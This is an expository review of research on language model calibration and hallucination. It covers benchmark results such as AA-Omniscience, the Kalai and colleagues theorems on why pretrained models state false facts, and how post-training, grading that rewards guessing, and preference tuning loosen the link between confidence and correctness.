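The models behind this average differ sharply. Michael and colleagues measured how much overconfidence grew with difficulty, on a scale where 0 means confidence keeps pace with the true probability and 1 means it does not respond at all. Claude Haiku 3, a small model, scored 0.996, GPT-4o scored 0.60 and DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.05. The five models marketed as reasoning models averaged 0.17, and the six others averaged 0.73. On LifeEval, the reasoning models' average confidence was within a point of their accuracy.

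Some of those reasoning models had probably memorised the life tables. A judge model found strong evidence of specific table values in about 71% of responses from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. It found almost none in responses from Claude Sonnet 3.7, which still scored 0.18, so memorisation is unlikely to explain the whole advantage. A bigger limitation is that LifeEval concerns a stranger's lifespan, where a model can work out the uncertainty from population statistics. A model has no such statistics for judging whether it has correctly remembered a chief executive's name.

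The arithmetic of the hard-easy effect also applies to comparisons between models. Ghosh and Panday (2026), in *The Dunning-Kruger Effect in Large Language Models*, report that the weakest of four models was the most overconfident, and compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect in humans. But all four models had average confidences between 86% and nearly 100%, so the least accurate was almost bound to have the largest gap between confidence and accuracy. The data also look unreliable. Kimi K2 scored 6.6% on HellaSwag, a four-option test on which random guessing would score about 25%, so the software may have misread its answers. Claude Haiku 4.5's confidences have a reported mean of 86 and standard deviation of 41, which is impossible because the maximum standard deviation for numbers between 0 and 100 with that mean is about 35.

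### Answering or declining

Most users never ask a model for a confidence score. AA-Omniscience, a test by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, instead measures whether a model answers when it doesn't know. The original version, described by Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) in *AA-Omniscience*, has 6,000 short-answer questions on 42 topics in law, health, business, software and other fields. Models get no search or other tools. The prompt instructs them to answer only if they are confident and states that declining is better than being wrong. A grading model marks each reply as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted.

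A correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1, and declining or a partly correct answer earns 0. The index is the total divided by the number of questions and multiplied by 100, so it runs from −100 to 100. (The scheme adapts a suggestion from the paper that introduced SimpleQA, OpenAI's 2024 set of short factual questions, which left the size of the penalty open.) The test also has a "hallucination rate":

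Hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly correct + declined)

The denominator leaves out every question the model got right. A rate of 70% therefore does not mean that 70% of the model's answers are false; it means that on questions where it failed to give the right answer, it gave a wrong one 70% of the time. If A is accuracy and H is the hallucination rate, both as fractions, then

Index = 100 × [A − H × (1 − A)]

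and very different values of A and H can produce the same index.

The leaderboard on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, as of 1 November 2026, has Gemini 4 Carbon first with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%. With an index of 46, it must have answered about 22% of the questions wrongly, a hallucination rate of about 69%. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate of any model, 4%. At that rate, an accuracy of 48% would be enough to match Fable's index. (Argon's own accuracy can't be much higher, or it would be in the top three.)

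| Per 100 questions | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68 | 22 | 10 | 46 |
| A model with 48% accuracy and Argon's 4% rate | 48 | 2 | 50 | 46 |

About one in four of Fable's full answers is wrong, compared with one in twenty-five for the more cautious model, which gives no full answer to half the questions. Which model is better depends on how heavily wrong answers are penalized. With a penalty of 2 points per wrong answer, the cautious model would score 44 and Fable 24. With a penalty of half a point, Fable would score 57 and the cautious model 47.

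With the actual penalty of 1 point, answering raises a model's expected index whenever its chance of being right is above 50%. A model that takes "only if confident" to mean 90% sure will decline many questions where a guess would have raised its expected index. So a low hallucination rate may reflect good self-assessment or just a high threshold for answering. The test can't separate the two, because it records whether the model chose to answer each question but not how confident it was.

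Artificial Analysis no longer uses the single index in its overall ranking of models. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the ranking now counts accuracy and the hallucination rate separately, with twice the weight on accuracy. Under that formula, the cautious model in the table would get 9.6 of 15 points, Fable would get about 8.3, and a model that declined every question would get 5. The ranking also includes a 1,000-question version of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, but counts only accuracy there, so a confident error scores the same as an admission of ignorance.

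Scores on the AA-Omniscience index have risen quickly. When Jackson and colleagues published the first results in November 2025, Claude 4.1 Opus led with 4.8, and only three of 36 models scored above zero. Part of the rise comes from models more often declining questions they would get wrong. In March 2026, Artificial Analysis listed Gemini 3 Pro with 56% accuracy and an index of 16, and Gemini 3.1 Pro with 55% accuracy and an index of 33. Accuracy was almost unchanged, but the implied hallucination rate fell from 91% to 49%. Not all newer models show this improvement. In April 2026, Artificial Analysis listed GPT-5.5 with the highest accuracy of any model, 57%, but an index of only 20, which implies a hallucination rate of about 86%.

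Comparing scores across the whole year is riskier. Artificial Analysis (2026) changed the grading in August, which raised scores slightly, and in October launched version 1.1, which removed questions that had become too easy and left 3,000. The original selection also put the models of 2025 at a disadvantage, because the question generator tested candidate questions on models from many laboratories to make sure the final set was difficult. Questions chosen partly because current models miss them will make those models look less knowledgeable and more overconfident than a fresh sample would. The test is fairer to later models, which were not used in that first selection.

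### Where the tests disagree

GPT-5 at high effort and Claude Opus 4.1 rank in opposite orders on ConfidenceBench and in the first AA-Omniscience results. On ConfidenceBench, where models state their confidence as a number, GPT-5 was better calibrated, with a Brier score of 0.121 against 0.191 for Opus 4.1 and an ECE of 0.076 against 0.124. GPT-5 did much worse on AA-Omniscience, which tests whether models decline questions they cannot answer. Its accuracy was 39% and its hallucination rate 81%, for an index of about −10, while Opus 4.1 ranked first.

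The comparison is imperfect because the questions differ and ConfidenceBench supplies four answer options. Still, the reversal fits the earlier evidence that a model's decision to answer doesn't always match its stated confidence. GPT-5 may be able to estimate its chances of being right reasonably well when the prompt requires an estimate, but still give answers that are unlikely to be right when the prompt doesn't. If so, good results on stated confidence do little to help someone who reads only the answer.

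None of these tests samples everyday questions. Jackson and colleagues wanted questions that only an expert in the field could answer. Fable 5.1's 22% share of wrong answers applies to questions like those and is weak evidence of how often it would be wrong about a capital city or the plot of a famous film. If a model answered 95% of someone's everyday questions correctly and guessed wrongly on 69% of the rest, its hallucination rate would be the same, but only about 3.5% of its replies would be wrong. The hallucination rate may also be higher in everyday use, because the test tells models to decline when unsure and users rarely do.

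## Why a calibrated base model still states false facts

Pretraining partly explains why language models answer when declining would be better. Kalai and colleagues prove that a base model that fits its training text well will produce some false statements, even if every sentence in that text is true. A model could avoid all false statements by replying "I don't know" to everything, or by only repeating sentences from an error-free corpus, but it would then be bad at giving realistic probabilities to text in general, which is what pretraining optimizes for.

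### Right one time in five

Suppose a model can learn from its training text that each of 1,000 people was born in the first five days of a particular month, and nothing more about their birthdays. When the next words have to be one person's birthday, a good base model gives each of the five dates a probability of 0.2. These probabilities are perfectly calibrated, because dates with a probability of 0.2 are right 20% of the time. But the model has to write a single date, so it will be wrong for about 800 of the 1,000 people. Greedy decoding doesn't help, since no date has a probability above 0.2.

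The model's probabilities are as good as the evidence allows, but if it assigns equal probability to five dates for a person and states only one, it will be wrong 80% of the time. It could avoid these errors by writing "I don't know", but a base model does so only about as often as its training text does. If writers admit ignorance about 30% of such people, the model will too, and it will state a wrong date for 56% of them.

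### From writing an answer to judging one

To show that such errors follow from fitting text in general, Kalai and colleagues compare writing an answer with an easier task, judging whether a given answer is valid. They imagine a pile of statements. Half come from the training text, which they assume to be free of errors, and half are plausible errors chosen uniformly at random. The base model can serve as a judge of this pile under a simple rule: call a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible errors. They then prove that

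err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The symbols have these meanings:

- err is the probability that a statement the model generates is an error.
- err_iiv is the share of the pile that the judge labels wrongly ("iiv" stands for "Is-It-Valid").
- |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements among all the plausible ones.
- δ is |p̂(A) − p(A)|, where A is the set of statements above the judge's threshold, p̂(A) is the total probability the model gives them, and p(A) is the share of the training text they make up.

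The same bound holds for questions if |V| is the largest number of valid responses to any one question and |E| is the smallest number of wrong responses to any one question.

The judge can make two kinds of mistake. If it accepts an error, the model must have given that error a probability above 1/|E|. The error makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the pile, so it adds at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv. If the judge rejects valid statements, some of the training text falls below the threshold. By the definition of δ, the model puts nearly as much probability below the threshold as the text does. Very little of that probability can go to valid statements, because there are only |V| of them and each gets at most 1/|E|, so the rest goes to errors.

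A person whose birthday never appears in the training text is a good test of the bound. If the model assigns each date a probability of 1/365, every date falls below the threshold of 1/364, so the judge rejects them all, including the right one. The judge therefore misclassifies half the pile, and δ is zero. The bound is then 1 − 1/364, or 99.725%, and the model's actual error rate is 364/365, or 99.726%.

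The bound can also be very loose. In the example with five likely dates, the actual error rate is 80% whichever dates count as plausible. If all 364 wrong dates count, the bound guarantees only that the error rate is at least about 0.8%, because the judge is rarely tested on one of the four likely wrong dates. If only the five likely dates count, the bound guarantees at least 75%.

### Why pretraining makes δ small

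Pretraining minimises the average penalty per statement in the training text, which is called cross-entropy. Suppose the statements in A make up 0.7 of the training text but the model gives them a total probability of only 0.6. One could multiply the probability of everything in A by a factor s, then rescale all the probabilities so that they add up to 1. The average penalty would change by

log(s·p̂(A) + 1 − p̂(A)) − p(A)·log s

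At s = 1, the slope of this expression is p̂(A) − p(A), and its absolute value is δ. Here the slope is −0.1, so a slightly larger s lowers the loss. The best value of s is about 1.56, which raises the model's total for A to 0.7 and lowers the loss by about 0.02 per statement. Whenever δ is nonzero, some such rescaling reduces the loss, so the model is not yet at an optimum.

The argument relies on the network being able to make such an adjustment and on training getting close to an optimum. Both assumptions seem reasonable for a large model, but neither is guaranteed. Kalai and colleagues point out that anyone with access to the model's probabilities can estimate δ by comparing the share of training samples above the threshold with the share of the model's output above it.

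A small δ is a very weak form of calibration. It concerns only one threshold, whereas ECE adds up gaps across the whole range of confidence. A model that gives every possible statement the same probability has a δ of zero even though it has learned nothing. This weakness extends the theorem to models that would do badly on ECE.

δ compares the model's probabilities with how often statements occur in text, whereas the calibration a reader cares about compares its confidence with how often its answers are correct. A system that declines whenever it is unsure, and is right 99% of the time when it answers with a confidence of 0.99, is well calibrated in the reader's sense. Its δ may still be large, because it writes "I don't know" far more often than the phrase appears in its training text. The theorem is therefore no reason to think that well-calibrated confidence causes false answers.

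### Facts that appear once

The bound depends mostly on err_iiv, which measures how well the model can tell valid statements from errors. Spelling follows patterns, so a model can learn to recognise a misspelt word it has never seen. Birthdays follow no such pattern, so knowing a thousand of them doesn't help a model predict the next person's. Kalai and colleagues call these arbitrary facts, and in their formal version the correct answer to each question is chosen at random, independently of all the others.

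For arbitrary facts they replace err_iiv with a quantity that one can count in the training data. The singleton rate, sr, is the number of questions that appear exactly once with an answer, divided by N, the total number of training examples. Suppose a corpus mentions birthdays 1,000 times. Fifty famous people account for 800 of the mentions, and the other 200 come from obituaries of 200 people who appear nowhere else. The singleton rate is 200/1,000, or 20%, although 80% of the people are singletons. A base model trained on a large corpus with this mix should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The full statement, which holds with a probability of at least 99%, is

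err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where min|E_c| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. For birthdays that number is 364, so the second term takes off about half a percentage point. The third takes off about 12 points if N is a million and half a point if N is a billion. With a singleton rate of 20% and δ at zero, the guaranteed error rate is thus about 8% for a million examples and 19% for a billion.

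The 200 people in the obituaries matter because they show how many people the corpus has missed. The model might remember every one of those 200 birthdays. The chance that the next observation will be something new is roughly the share of past observations that occurred only once, an estimate that I. J. Good published in 1953 and that goes back to Alan Turing. If one of the 1,000 mentions is removed at random, the other 999 leave out that person's birthday only if it was a singleton, which has a probability of 20%. The next mention is in nearly the same position as the removed one. So about 20% of future mentions will concern someone whose birthday the model has never seen, and a guess at a date will almost always be wrong.

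The 20% therefore applies to questions that arrive in the same proportions as in the training text. A user may get no errors when asking only about Einstein, but mostly errors when asking about people the corpus missed. Kalai and colleagues also prove that the floor is nearly exact, by showing that an efficient algorithm with a δ of zero can have an error rate at most slightly above the singleton rate.

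*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the *Nature* version of the paper, makes the same distinction between one-off details, where errors are unavoidable for a pretrained model, and recurring regularities such as grammar, where they are not. A model can still fail on regularities if it is poorly suited to the task. For example, in ten trials DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", whereas the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out and found one.

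### The earlier theorem

The singleton bound extends a result from *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023), whose setting has no questions and no "I don't know" answers. The model only generates documents, each with at most one arbitrary fact. The result assumes that false statements vastly outnumber true ones and that every statement missing from the training data is equally likely to be true. The hallucination rate is then at least the share of facts that appear once in the training data, minus miscalibration and terms that are small for large corpora. Miscalibration here is a stricter measure than δ, because it groups statements by the probability the model gives them and compares that probability with the group's average frequency in the text.

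Kalai and Vempala apply this theorem to posts about who ate what for lunch. If half of such posts report something that appears nowhere else, a calibrated model should invent about half of the lunches it describes. Invented references to books and articles were among the best-known hallucinations at the time, but a real article usually appears in several places, such as other papers' reference lists and its author's web page. Few references appear only once, so the theorem doesn't explain why models make them up. Kalai and Vempala suggest that limited model capacity may be the cause. The theorem also doesn't apply to arithmetic, because sums follow rules.

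The bound also assumes that facts never change, so it does not account for errors caused by outdated information, such as naming Tim Cook as Apple's chief executive in September 2026.

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, point out that the framework has no real notion of truth, since a "fact" is anything the source of the training text could produce. They also show that one of the two main bounds fails on large corpora because, without an extra assumption about the probabilities of unseen statements, it contains a term that grows with the number of documents. If at most a million statements are true and a billion remain unseen, the bound is useless by the time the corpus reaches 1,000 documents. It therefore doesn't rule out the possibility that more data alone would remove hallucination. They prove new bounds that avoid this problem.

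The paper also finds that giving up calibration does not help a model avoid hallucination if it still produces new statements. Hallucination depends on "innovation", the probability a model gives to statements absent from its training data. A calibrated model must innovate if its data leave out many facts, and innovation then leads to hallucination with high probability.

This result follows largely from the assumption that unseen statements are all equally likely to be true. With a million truths among a billion candidates, only about one new statement in a thousand would be true. A model that has learned how grammar, geography or family relationships work can do much better. I read the result as applying to facts like birthdays or what someone ate for lunch, where past examples don't help predict the next one.

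### An experiment with repeated facts

Miao and Kearns (2025) ran the first experiments on this relationship in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*. They trained bigram models, which predict each item from the one before it, on 10,000 samples of film records listing an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. They varied how often the records repeated to move the share of facts seen once from 0 to 100%. As that share increased, the share of false records in the output rose roughly linearly from about 0 to about 50%.

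The direction of the result fits the theorem. A hallucination rate of 50% when every fact was a singleton doesn't contradict it, because miscalibration also rose and the bound subtracts miscalibration. But Miao and Kearns used the inequality as a guide and did not strictly test it, because the strength of the relationship varied a lot between models and datasets.

They then tried to reduce hallucination by deliberately making calibration worse. They fine-tuned T5-small, a small language model, on invented biographies in which about 28% of the facts appeared only once, and late in training they repeated 5% of the examples ten times. Hallucination fell by roughly 40%. Accuracy on direct questions stayed about the same, although ordinary training would have kept improving it slowly. On two GPT-2 models, whose design is closer to that of today's chatbots, late repetition made hallucination worse,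 but early repetition reduced it by 8 to 10%.

The 40% figure is for biographies that the model wrote without a prompt, so the model could improve by writing more often about people it had seen many times. That kind of improvement does not help someone who asks about a particular person. The models are also tiny by current standards, and the paper lists its reviewers as A.K. of OpenAI and S.S.V. of Georgia Tech, presumably Kalai and Vempala themselves. An independent test on a large model would be much stronger evidence.

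### Is hallucination inevitable?

Other researchers have made a far broader claim. *Hallucination is Inevitable* is the title of a 2024 paper which concludes that any computable language model must hallucinate, whatever its architecture, training data or prompts. Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, give a short version of the proof. List all possible models and all possible inputs. Then define the correct answer to input number i as something other than what model number i outputs. Every model is now wrong about at least one input. (They go on to claim infinitely many errors for each model, but their formula, k mod (k + 1), always equals k, so the printed construction reaches each model only once. A list that returns to every model again and again would repair it.)

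The proof works by choosing the "correct" answers to contradict the models, and it does not show how often a model would be wrong about birthdays or chief executives. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) accepts the proof but shows that the probability of an error can be made as small as one likes, given good enough data and a suitable algorithm. Errors in practice must then come from the data or the algorithm. This is consistent with the singleton bound, since a corpus that repeated every fact would have a singleton rate of zero, though no real corpus repeats the birthday of every private citizen.

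Mohsin and colleagues also use the halting problem, the task of deciding whether a given program will ever stop. No program can solve it in every case, so a model that must answer yes or no will be wrong infinitely often. This conclusion depends on requiring the model to answer. *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025) argues that hallucination is in a sense inevitable, because no model can guarantee correct generalisation to situations unlike its training data, but it also argues that "I don't know" should not simply count as a wrong answer. Mohsin and colleagues object that refusing reveals incompleteness, which is true, but a model that refuses has not given a false answer.

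Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination is inevitable only for base models. As a counterexample to the claim that all language models must hallucinate, they describe a system that answers from a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. It would never hallucinate, though it would leave most questions unanswered. Kalai and Vempala had already warned against applying their theorem beyond base models. Further pretraining won't produce the cautious system, because writing "I don't know" more often than it appears in the training text raises the loss. Post-training can reward that reply, but Kalai and colleagues argue that it often doesn't, because most tests give no credit for it.

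## How post-training separates confidence from correctness

The best-known evidence that post-training can damage calibration is two plots in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which Kalai and colleagues reprint. The plots compare GPT-4's confidence with its accuracy on multiple-choice questions, where confidence is the probability the model assigned to an answer's letter. The base model was well calibrated, but calibration was clearly worse after reinforcement learning.

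OpenAI found that the base and post-trained versions did equally well, on average, on the multiple-choice questions from the exams it tried, so lost knowledge doesn't seem to be why post-training separates confidence from correctness. But the plots cover only one model from 2023, and they don't show what happens when a model answers in its own words.

### Base and post-trained models since GPT-4

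Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, extended the comparison to free-text answers. They drew 50 responses to each question and grouped those with the same meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted together. They took the share of responses in the largest group as the model's confidence. They ran more than 650 tests on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using two sets of factual questions and two of maths problems. Base models that answered directly were nearly always well calibrated, even those with under a billion parameters. Post-trained models were often poorly calibrated, and most of the poorly calibrated ones were overconfident.

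Three versions of Mistral 7B help show which stage of post-training worsens calibration. The base model and a version with only supervised finetuning were fairly well calibrated. A version that had also gone through direct preference optimization (DPO), a form of preference tuning, was much worse calibrated.

Nakkiran and colleagues attribute the difference to what each kind of training optimizes. Their argument extends the earlier one about δ from a single threshold to every level of confidence. If a base model gives its top answers 70% probability but they are right only 60% of the time, lowering the 70% to 60% would reduce the pretraining penalty. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no such adjustment would reduce the penalty. They assume, with only partial theoretical support, that pretraining finds every such adjustment that is easy for the network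 to learn. DPO and reinforcement learning optimize something else, so the theory doesn't predict calibration after them, though it doesn't rule it out.

Müller and colleagues did find that agreement between samples was well calibrated in post-trained models, but many of their questions asked for a yes-or-no verdict on a given option, which may explain the difference. Both studies used mostly open models. Companies rarely release the base versions of their leading models, so outsiders can't repeat the GPT-4 comparison on them.

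### Why guessing wins on most tests

Kalai and colleagues put much of the blame for confident errors on the way researchers grade models. Most tests award 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If an answer has probability p of being correct, giving it earns an expected

p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

points. Abstaining earns 0, so guessing is better whenever p is above zero. Even a random date offered as a stranger's birthday is worth 1/365 of a point.

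Suppose two models both know the answers to 60 out of 100 questions. One declines to answer the other 40. The second guesses at them and gets 8 right, so it scores 68 to the first model's 60 and ranks higher, even though it made 32 false statements and the first made none.

Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The exception was WildBench, where a language model grades replies on a ten-point scale, but an admission of ignorance may still score lower there than a fair answer that contains a hallucination. Developers who choose training methods by their results on such tests will tend to favour models that guess.

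The proof shows which behaviour maximizes a score, but not how much of any model's guessing comes from the pressure to maximize it. Gemini 4 Argon's 4% hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience suggests that a developer can train a model to decline to answer despite that pressure.

### Rewarding the lucky guess

The link is more direct when the same score is the training reward. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program compares each answer with the known solution and gives a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. A lucky guess gets the same reward as an answer the model could give reliably. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) describes this incentive to guess and adds that this training can concentrate most of a model's probability on a single output.

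A small example shows why. Suppose that, for a certain kind of question, the available evidence makes answer A right 40% of the time, B 35% and C 25%. A model that gives the three answers in those proportions has an expected reward of

0.40² + 0.35² + 0.25² = 0.345

A model that always gives answer A has an expected reward of 0.40. In general, if the model gives answer a with probability π_a and that answer is right with probability p_a, the expected reward is Σ_a π_a p_a. This is highest when the model always gives the answer most likely to be right. The pretraining penalty is lowest when π_a equals p_a for every answer. Training on the reward therefore pushes the model's probability for A from 0.40 towards 1, while A is still right only 40% of the time.

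Actual training usually stops well short of that extreme. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports training Qwen3-8B, an open model, on maths problems with a right-or-wrong reward. During training, the model's average confidence on a 2024 mathematics competition rose, and a measure of its overconfidence increased from 0.312 to 0.362. The model was already very overconfident, so this training made an existing problem moderately worse. Competition maths may also be a poor guide to factual questions.

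A right-or-wrong reward doesn't depend on the confidence a model states, so a model can write "I'm certain" beside every answer without lowering its reward. Damani and colleagues therefore add a calibration term to the reward.

### Preference for confident wording

Many requests have no answer key, so developers also train on human preferences. People compare two replies to the same prompt, and a second network, called a reward model, learns to predict which one they will choose. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to produce replies that the reward model scores highly. If people can't easily check a fact, a confident tone may influence their choice.

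A 2025 study by Leng and colleagues found that reward models often gave higher scores to replies that expressed high confidence, whether or not the replies were correct (cited in Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026, *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*).

Even a slight preference can have a large effect. In the standard design, the difference between two replies' rewards is the logarithm of the odds that people prefer one to the other. If people choose the confident version of a reply 60% of the time, the difference is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Training usually includes a penalty for moving away from the original model. If the strength of that penalty is β, the ideal result of training multiplies the odds of the confident version by

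exp(0.41/β)

At β = 1 the factor is 1.5, so two versions that began equally likely end up at 60% and 40%. At β = 0.1 the factor is about 58, and they end up at about 98% and 2%. The probabilities of two different answers to a question can diverge in the same way. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite another 2025 study, in which Xiao and colleagues attribute miscalibration to "preference collapse", where training concentrates probability on the preferred answer and neglects alternatives that may be correct.

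Preference training can still make a model more truthful. Kalai and colleagues note that it has made models less likely to repeat conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. A model can therefore give fewer false answers after post-training, even as its confidence becomes less reliable for identifying which answers are false.

### Overconfidence in a model's own answers

Post-training usually introduces two changes at once. Instruction tuning, the name many papers give to the training that turns a base model into an assistant, changes the weights. The model also starts to receive its input in a chat format, with special markers that separate the user's messages from its own replies. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues separated the two by running instruction-tuned models both with and without the chat format, and comparing them with their base versions. They used two sizes each of Llama 3.1,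 Qwen3 and Gemma 3, from 4 to 70 billion parameters, and multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects. Confidence came from the probabilities of the answer letters. Averaging their figures for the six models gives:

| Version | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, plain text | 68.1% | 0.062 | 0.153 |
| Instruction-tuned, plain text | 71.8% | 0.193 | 0.217 |
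| Instruction-tuned, chat format | 72.9% | 0.220 | 0.232 |

Instruction tuning accounts for 0.131 of the total rise in ECE and the chat format for 0.027. ECE rose at both steps for every model, but by very different amounts. The larger Llama went from 0.057 to 0.109, and the smaller Gemma from 0.062 to 0.421. That Gemma model got 42% of the questions wrong, so an ECE of 0.42 is about what it would have if it gave almost 100% to whichever option it chose. (The paper describes these scores as covering all four options, but a Brier score as high as this model's 0.416 is impossible on that basis at 58% accuracy. The scores probably cover only the chosen option.)

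The experiment can't show which stage of instruction tuning weakened the link between confidence and correctness, because the released models had already been through all of them. The Mistral comparison suggests that preference training did, but Zhu and colleagues, in a 2023 study that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite, also attribute the problem to synthetic training data.

The models were less well calibrated when asked to state their confidence. The researchers presented each of the four options as the answer in turn and asked for a percentage. One option in four is correct, so a calibrated model's percentages should average 25%. The average ECE was 0.61 for the tuned models in chat format and 0.39 for the base models. Post-training made the calibration of stated confidence worse, but it was already poor in the base models, even though the probabilities they assign to answers are well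 calibrated.

The models were more confident in an answer when it appeared in their own turn of a chat than when the same answer appeared in the user's message. Presenting it as the user's lowered average confidence by 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on how the researchers asked. This may be surprising, because chatbots often agree too readily with their users. The change also lowered ECE by 0.10 for P(True), the probability of the "true" option, by 0.18 for percentages, and by 0.26 for a choice of seven phrases from "very low" to "very high". The paper's headline figure of "up to 26%" refers to this last result, which is an absolute drop of 0.26 in ECE, not a relative drop of 26%.

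Most of the improvement may come from a general drop in confidence. For percentages and phrases, ECE fell by almost exactly as much as average confidence did. Any general drop would help in this test, because three of the four answers presented to the model were wrong. ECE fell less, by 0.06 to 0.18, on a version of MMLU without listed options. One prompt referred to "your answer" and the other to "the answer", which could also explain part of the effect.

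The effect extends to at least one commercial model, GPT-5.2, where presenting the answer as the user's own lowered ECE by 0.08 to 0.11. The test didn't include a base version of GPT-5.2, so it can't show how much of the model's overconfidence came from post-training.

### A signal that the stated number misses

A model's internal activity can predict its accuracy better than the confidence it states. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, studied Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B. Each layer of these networks represents the text so far as a long list of numbers, called activations. Miao and Ungar trained a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results:

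predicted accuracy = w · h + b

Here h is the list of activations, w is the list of weights and b is a constant. To train the probe, researchers sampled 50 answers to each question and adjusted w and b so that the probe's prediction matched the share of answers that were correct. In the base version of Qwen2.5, the probe's output had a correlation of 0.80 with actual accuracy, although the prompt asked only for an answer and didn't mention confidence.

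A second probe predicted the confidence the model would state. If the two probes relied on the same information, their weights should point in similar directions, with the cosine of the angle between them close to 1. The cosine was below 0.04 in every layer, so the directions were almost perpendicular. Different weights sometimes predict equally well, so a single pair of directions could be misleading. Miao and Ungar therefore also compared ten directions for each quantity, and the two sets were about as far apart as randomly chosen ones.

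This relationship depended on the prompt. A related pair of directions was weakly aligned (cosine up to 0.26) when the prompt asked only for confidence, but the cosine fell as low as −0.63 when the prompt also asked for a solution. Miao and Ungar call this "reasoning contamination" and attribute it to interference from solving the problem. But their prompt asked for the confidence first, and they recorded the activations before the model had written anything, so being asked to solve the problem may be enough to cause the effect.

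To test whether the second direction influences stated confidence, the researchers added a multiple of it to the activations while the model was writing, a technique called steering. A direction taken from base Qwen2.5 moved the instruction-tuned version's average confidence from 88% down to 39% or up to 99%, depending on the multiple. This is good evidence that the mechanism behind stated confidence survives post-training, but it doesn't show that the accuracy signal does too.

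They then used the accuracy probe to choose how much to steer on each question. For example, if the probe predicted 30% accuracy, they steered the model towards stating about 30% confidence. On maths problems, ECE fell from 0.149 to 0.037 for Llama, from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral and from 0.360 to 0.107 for Qwen. These are reductions by factors of about 4, 11 and 3, although the paper's text gives a range of 4 to 7.

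The method needs access to a model's activations and a set of questions with known answers, so a user of a commercial chatbot can't apply it. It also makes its estimate before the model answers, so it can't tell a right answer from a wrong one to the same question. Any estimator based only on a question's difficulty has the same limitation. A developer who only wanted a calibrated number could display the probe's prediction without steering.

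All three models have 7 or 8 billion parameters, and Miao and Ungar leave open whether larger models have the same separation. The result is therefore a plausible explanation for poor stated confidence in frontier systems, but it is not yet evidence about them.

### Inside the choice to answer or decline

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, found a similar gap between what a network's activations contain and what the model does. They studied ten instruction-tuned models with 3 to 14 billion parameters from the Qwen 3.5, Gemma 3, Llama 3, Ministral 3 and Phi-4 families. Some of the questions they asked the models had no definite answer, and others came with documents that lacked the information needed to answer them.

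Just before a model writes its first token, the researchers compared two scores:

Δ = (highest score of a token that begins an answer) − (highest score of a token that begins an abstention)

If Δ is positive, the model is more likely to start answering than to start abstaining. In one example Δ was 3.25, which makes the most likely answering token about 26 times as probable as the most likely abstaining token. The sign of Δ matched what the model then did in 97.6% of cases. Δ separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.81, but it was positive for 27% of the unanswerable ones.

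Δ is approximately a sum of contributions from the network's components, so the researchers could search for the most important ones. They gave each component an adjustable gate and trained the gates to raise Δ on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. They then pushed all the gates to close and, separately, to open. The gates that resisted this pressure marked the important components, a median of 5.2% of all components. Those that promote answering tended to be in earlier layers. Those that promote abstaining tended to be in later layers, where their effect was often too weak to outweigh the push towards answering.

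Strengthening the abstaining components cut the share of unanswerable questions that the models answered from 30% to 20%, but it raised the share of answerable questions they declined from 32% to 42%. A small separate network that took the contributions of the important components as input did better. It chose correctly between answering and declining 81% of the time, compared with 69% for the sign of Δ, and it declined only 13% of the answerable questions. So the components contain information about whether a question is answerable, and some of it is lost when the model adds up their contributions.

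The method also worked on Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 35B, but Nguyen and colleagues didn't test the leading commercial models. They didn't test base models either, so the study can't show whether post-training created the pattern. It also doesn't cover wrong answers to answerable questions, such as when a private person's birthday is.

### When longer reasoning helps

Several studies have found that reasoning models' stated confidence is more reliable than that of other models, even though reasoning models go through a great deal of reinforcement learning, often with right-or-wrong rewards. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) compared reasoning models with similar models that don't reason at length. The reasoning models were better on every calibration measure in 33 of 36 settings. They were better calibrated even on questions that mainly test knowledge, where their accuracy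 was about the same. *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?* (Han, Lee and colleagues at Scale AI, 2025) found that both models had much lower calibration error than their predecessors on Humanity's Last Exam.

The first of these papers attributes the advantage to behaviors such as exploring alternatives and checking answers, which let a model revise its confidence as it reasons. This makes sense because a model generates its stated confidence from the text it has already written. If that text considers two names for a company's chief executive and gives no reason to choose between them, the model can state a lower confidence.

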